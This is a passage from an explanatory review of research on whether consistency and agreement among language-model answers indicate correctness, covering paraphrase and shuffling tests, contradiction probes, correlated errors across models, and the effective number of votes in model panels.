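Rephrasing a question shows whether the answer depends on the wording. Ding's audit, in which students wrote their own prompts, provides some indirect evidence that many confident errors survive a change of prompt. An error counted as confident if at least 80% of a student's samples agreed and at most 30% were right. With GPT-4.1, 50% of the GPQA questions produced a confident error for at least one student, and 28% did so for every student who ran them. On some questions, every sample from every student gave the same wrong option. However, each question went to only two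 or three students on average, and their prompts probably varied less than deliberate paraphrases would.

Shuffling the answer options can reveal a model's preference for a particular letter, and it can also expose right answers that were lucky. In Ding's shuffling test, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, but these drops are uncertain because the test had 48 questions.

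A stronger test is to ask about the opposite claim. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of asking a model whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, and a program can detect this without doing any arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, so the rate at which they accept the same false claim must be at least as high as the rate at which this happens.

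But the test misses an error when the model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other. A model that has firmly learned a false belief would probably answer this way every time. Gorbett and colleagues found that contradictions made up 30–78% of the shared errors in text answers, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes.

Neighbourhood consistency extends the idea to related facts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 2,000 factual questions with an average of about eight related questions each. They score a fact by multiplying two numbers, the share of samples that answer the main question correctly and the geometric mean of that share over the related questions. If a model always gets the main question right and gets four related questions right in 90%, 80%, 100% and 20% of samples, the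 score is

1.0 × (0.9 × 0.8 × 1.0 × 0.2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.62

One weak neighbour therefore pulls the score down sharply.

To test the score, the researchers altered the context. In one example, a model always correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other agents in the prompt favoured him. Across 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples, misleading context cut accuracy to 33.8%. Accuracy fell less on facts with high scores. When one other agent gave misleading input, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 16% on roughly the third of facts with the highest scores and by 26% on those with the lowest.

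This shows which right answers are fragile, but not which unanimous answers are wrong. Xu and colleagues tested only facts the models already got right, and computing the score requires knowing the correct answers to both the main and the related questions. A version for unknown answers would have to check whether the model's replies are consistent with each other, for example whether a birth year matches the stated age at death. It would also need wrong answers to change under pressure more often than right ones, which these experiments don't show.

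A model could also be coherent and wrong. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models applying concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after accounting for benchmark scores. So agreement across related questions, like agreement across samples, needs to be tested against known answers.

### Looking the answer up

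Retrieval and tools can bring in facts that no model involved has learned. A search can find a court ruling issued after training ended, and a model can run a program to calculate a result instead of recalling a plausible one. For their law benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access. Retrieval would help with several of the questions that nearly every model missed, because they depended on a recent ruling or on a document that the prompt didn't include, and voting could not supply either.

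But retrieval can introduce errors of its own. Manrique and colleagues cite an American study in which commercial legal research tools that retrieve sources answered 17% to 33% of queries incorrectly. A model can also give a false answer because of a bad source when it would otherwise have given a true one. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B on two groups of facts, those with the highest neighbourhood scores and those with the lowest, and it almost always answered both correctly. When they added misleading material from sources such as blogs, news reports and academic papers, the model lost 13% of its accuracy on the highest-scoring facts and about 20% on the lowest-scoring ones.

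If all the samples rely on the same misleading document, their agreement is no better evidence than agreement among samples generated from the model's memory. Even separate searches can return the same mistake if their sources copied one another.

### Do other models make the same mistake?

Tan and colleagues justify their cross-model probe by pointing out that different models rarely share self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

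Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found much more overlap on multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

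Ding found something similar for GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and one of the Claude models were both wrong, they chose the same option 50–71% of the time, compared with the 27–38% expected from each model's preferences among the answer letters. Each figure is based on only 12 to 15 questions, and the excess for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

Manrique and colleagues report the highest figure, from a test of 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and they conclude that the correct answers are present in the group but that voting can't recover them.

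That conclusion goes too far, for two reasons. First, fifteen random guesses among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions, so the 98.4% is no evidence of knowledge. Second, the average model was right about 75% of the time, and the vote beat 11 of the 15. It lost only to the four strongest, and identifying them first requires testing the models on questions with known answers.

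### Format and measure

Multiple-choice questions make matching errors more likely. With four options there are only three ways to be wrong, and one of them is often designed to be tempting. Althoubi found that two wrong answers from the same model matched 59–77% of the time on multiple-choice questions, but only 10–59% of the time on mathematics problems with open answers. Tan and colleagues also used open answers, so two models that both failed a question could name different people or places.

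But format doesn't fully explain why models share errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when models failed the same open-ended MATH problem, they gave the same wrong answer about half the time. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined invented names in computer code, where a model can write anything. It found that 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with only 25% of the other invented names. The study suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to the same confusions about modules, while the other errors depend more on context.

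The studies also measure different things, and this probably explains more of the disagreement. Suppose one model makes a self-consistent error on 100 questions, and a second model does as follows on the same questions:

| Second model's result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right | 70 |
| Wrong, with a different answer | 12 |
| Same wrong answer, but not in every sample | 8 |
| Same wrong answer in every sample | 10 |

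For the same two models, the overlap is 10% by Tan and colleagues' measure and 60% by Kim and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues count only the questions that both models got wrong, and the two gave the same wrong answer on 18 of those 30. The 9.6% that Tan and colleagues report also comes from a single pair of models, and the second was five times as large as the first, so it was probably right on many of the questions.

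Some studies count only whether models fail on the same questions, which would give 30% here. *HalluScore* (2026) uses such a measure and reports an overlap of 61.6% between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, but below 35% between GPT-5 and most other models. Two models that fail on the same question may still give different answers, and comparing those answers would show that at least one is wrong.

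The 87% for Colombian law may partly reflect how it was averaged. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model failed counts as 100%, and a question that two models failed would average 67% even if both chose at random among three wrong options.

Errors in the answer key also create false overlap, especially among accurate models, because models that give the true answer all appear to make the same mistake. In Ding's comparison, all four models answered D to a question whose listed answer was B. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences in difficulty or for wrong answers that are nearly right.

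For someone using a second model as a check, the useful figure in the example is 18%, the share of the first model's errors that the second would repeat. The check would expose the other 82%, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever the second model got something wrong that the first had right.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

The formula that Fang and colleagues used for pooled responses also works for a panel of models. It gives the effective number of votes, an estimate of how many independent voters would be equally informative:

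effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. Five models with r = 0.35 count as 5 / 2.4, or about two votes. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/0.35, or about 2.9.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. It assumes that all models have the same error rate and that every pair has the same correlation, r. Estimating r requires questions with known answers, and the estimate applies only to similar questions. The formula also describes the precision of the panel's average, not how often its majority is right.

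Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes nine models from seven families were worth. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority of 100 human annotators set the correct answer. Assuming the same error correlation between every pair of models (r = 0.39), the nine were worth 2.18 votes. A method without that assumption gave 2.16. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model (71.8%), whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was evidence of a correct answer, but much weaker evidence than nine independent votes, which would have made the answer nearly certain.

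A low number of effective votes doesn't make a panel useless. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, estimated that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every one of them. A high number doesn't make a panel good either, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found when models judged which of two responses was better:

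| Panel | Models | r | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Their majority vote was still the most accurate, because they made few errors. Adding the five small models to the six frontier models raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83, but raised majority accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

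Gorbett and colleagues explain this by splitting shared error into two parts. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.36. Both will accept the same false claim in 13.0% of cases. Reducing r to 0.26 lowers this to 11.1%, while keeping r at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 20% lowers it to 9.8%. When Gorbett and colleagues compared probes on 15 open models, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a weaker one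 from a different family.
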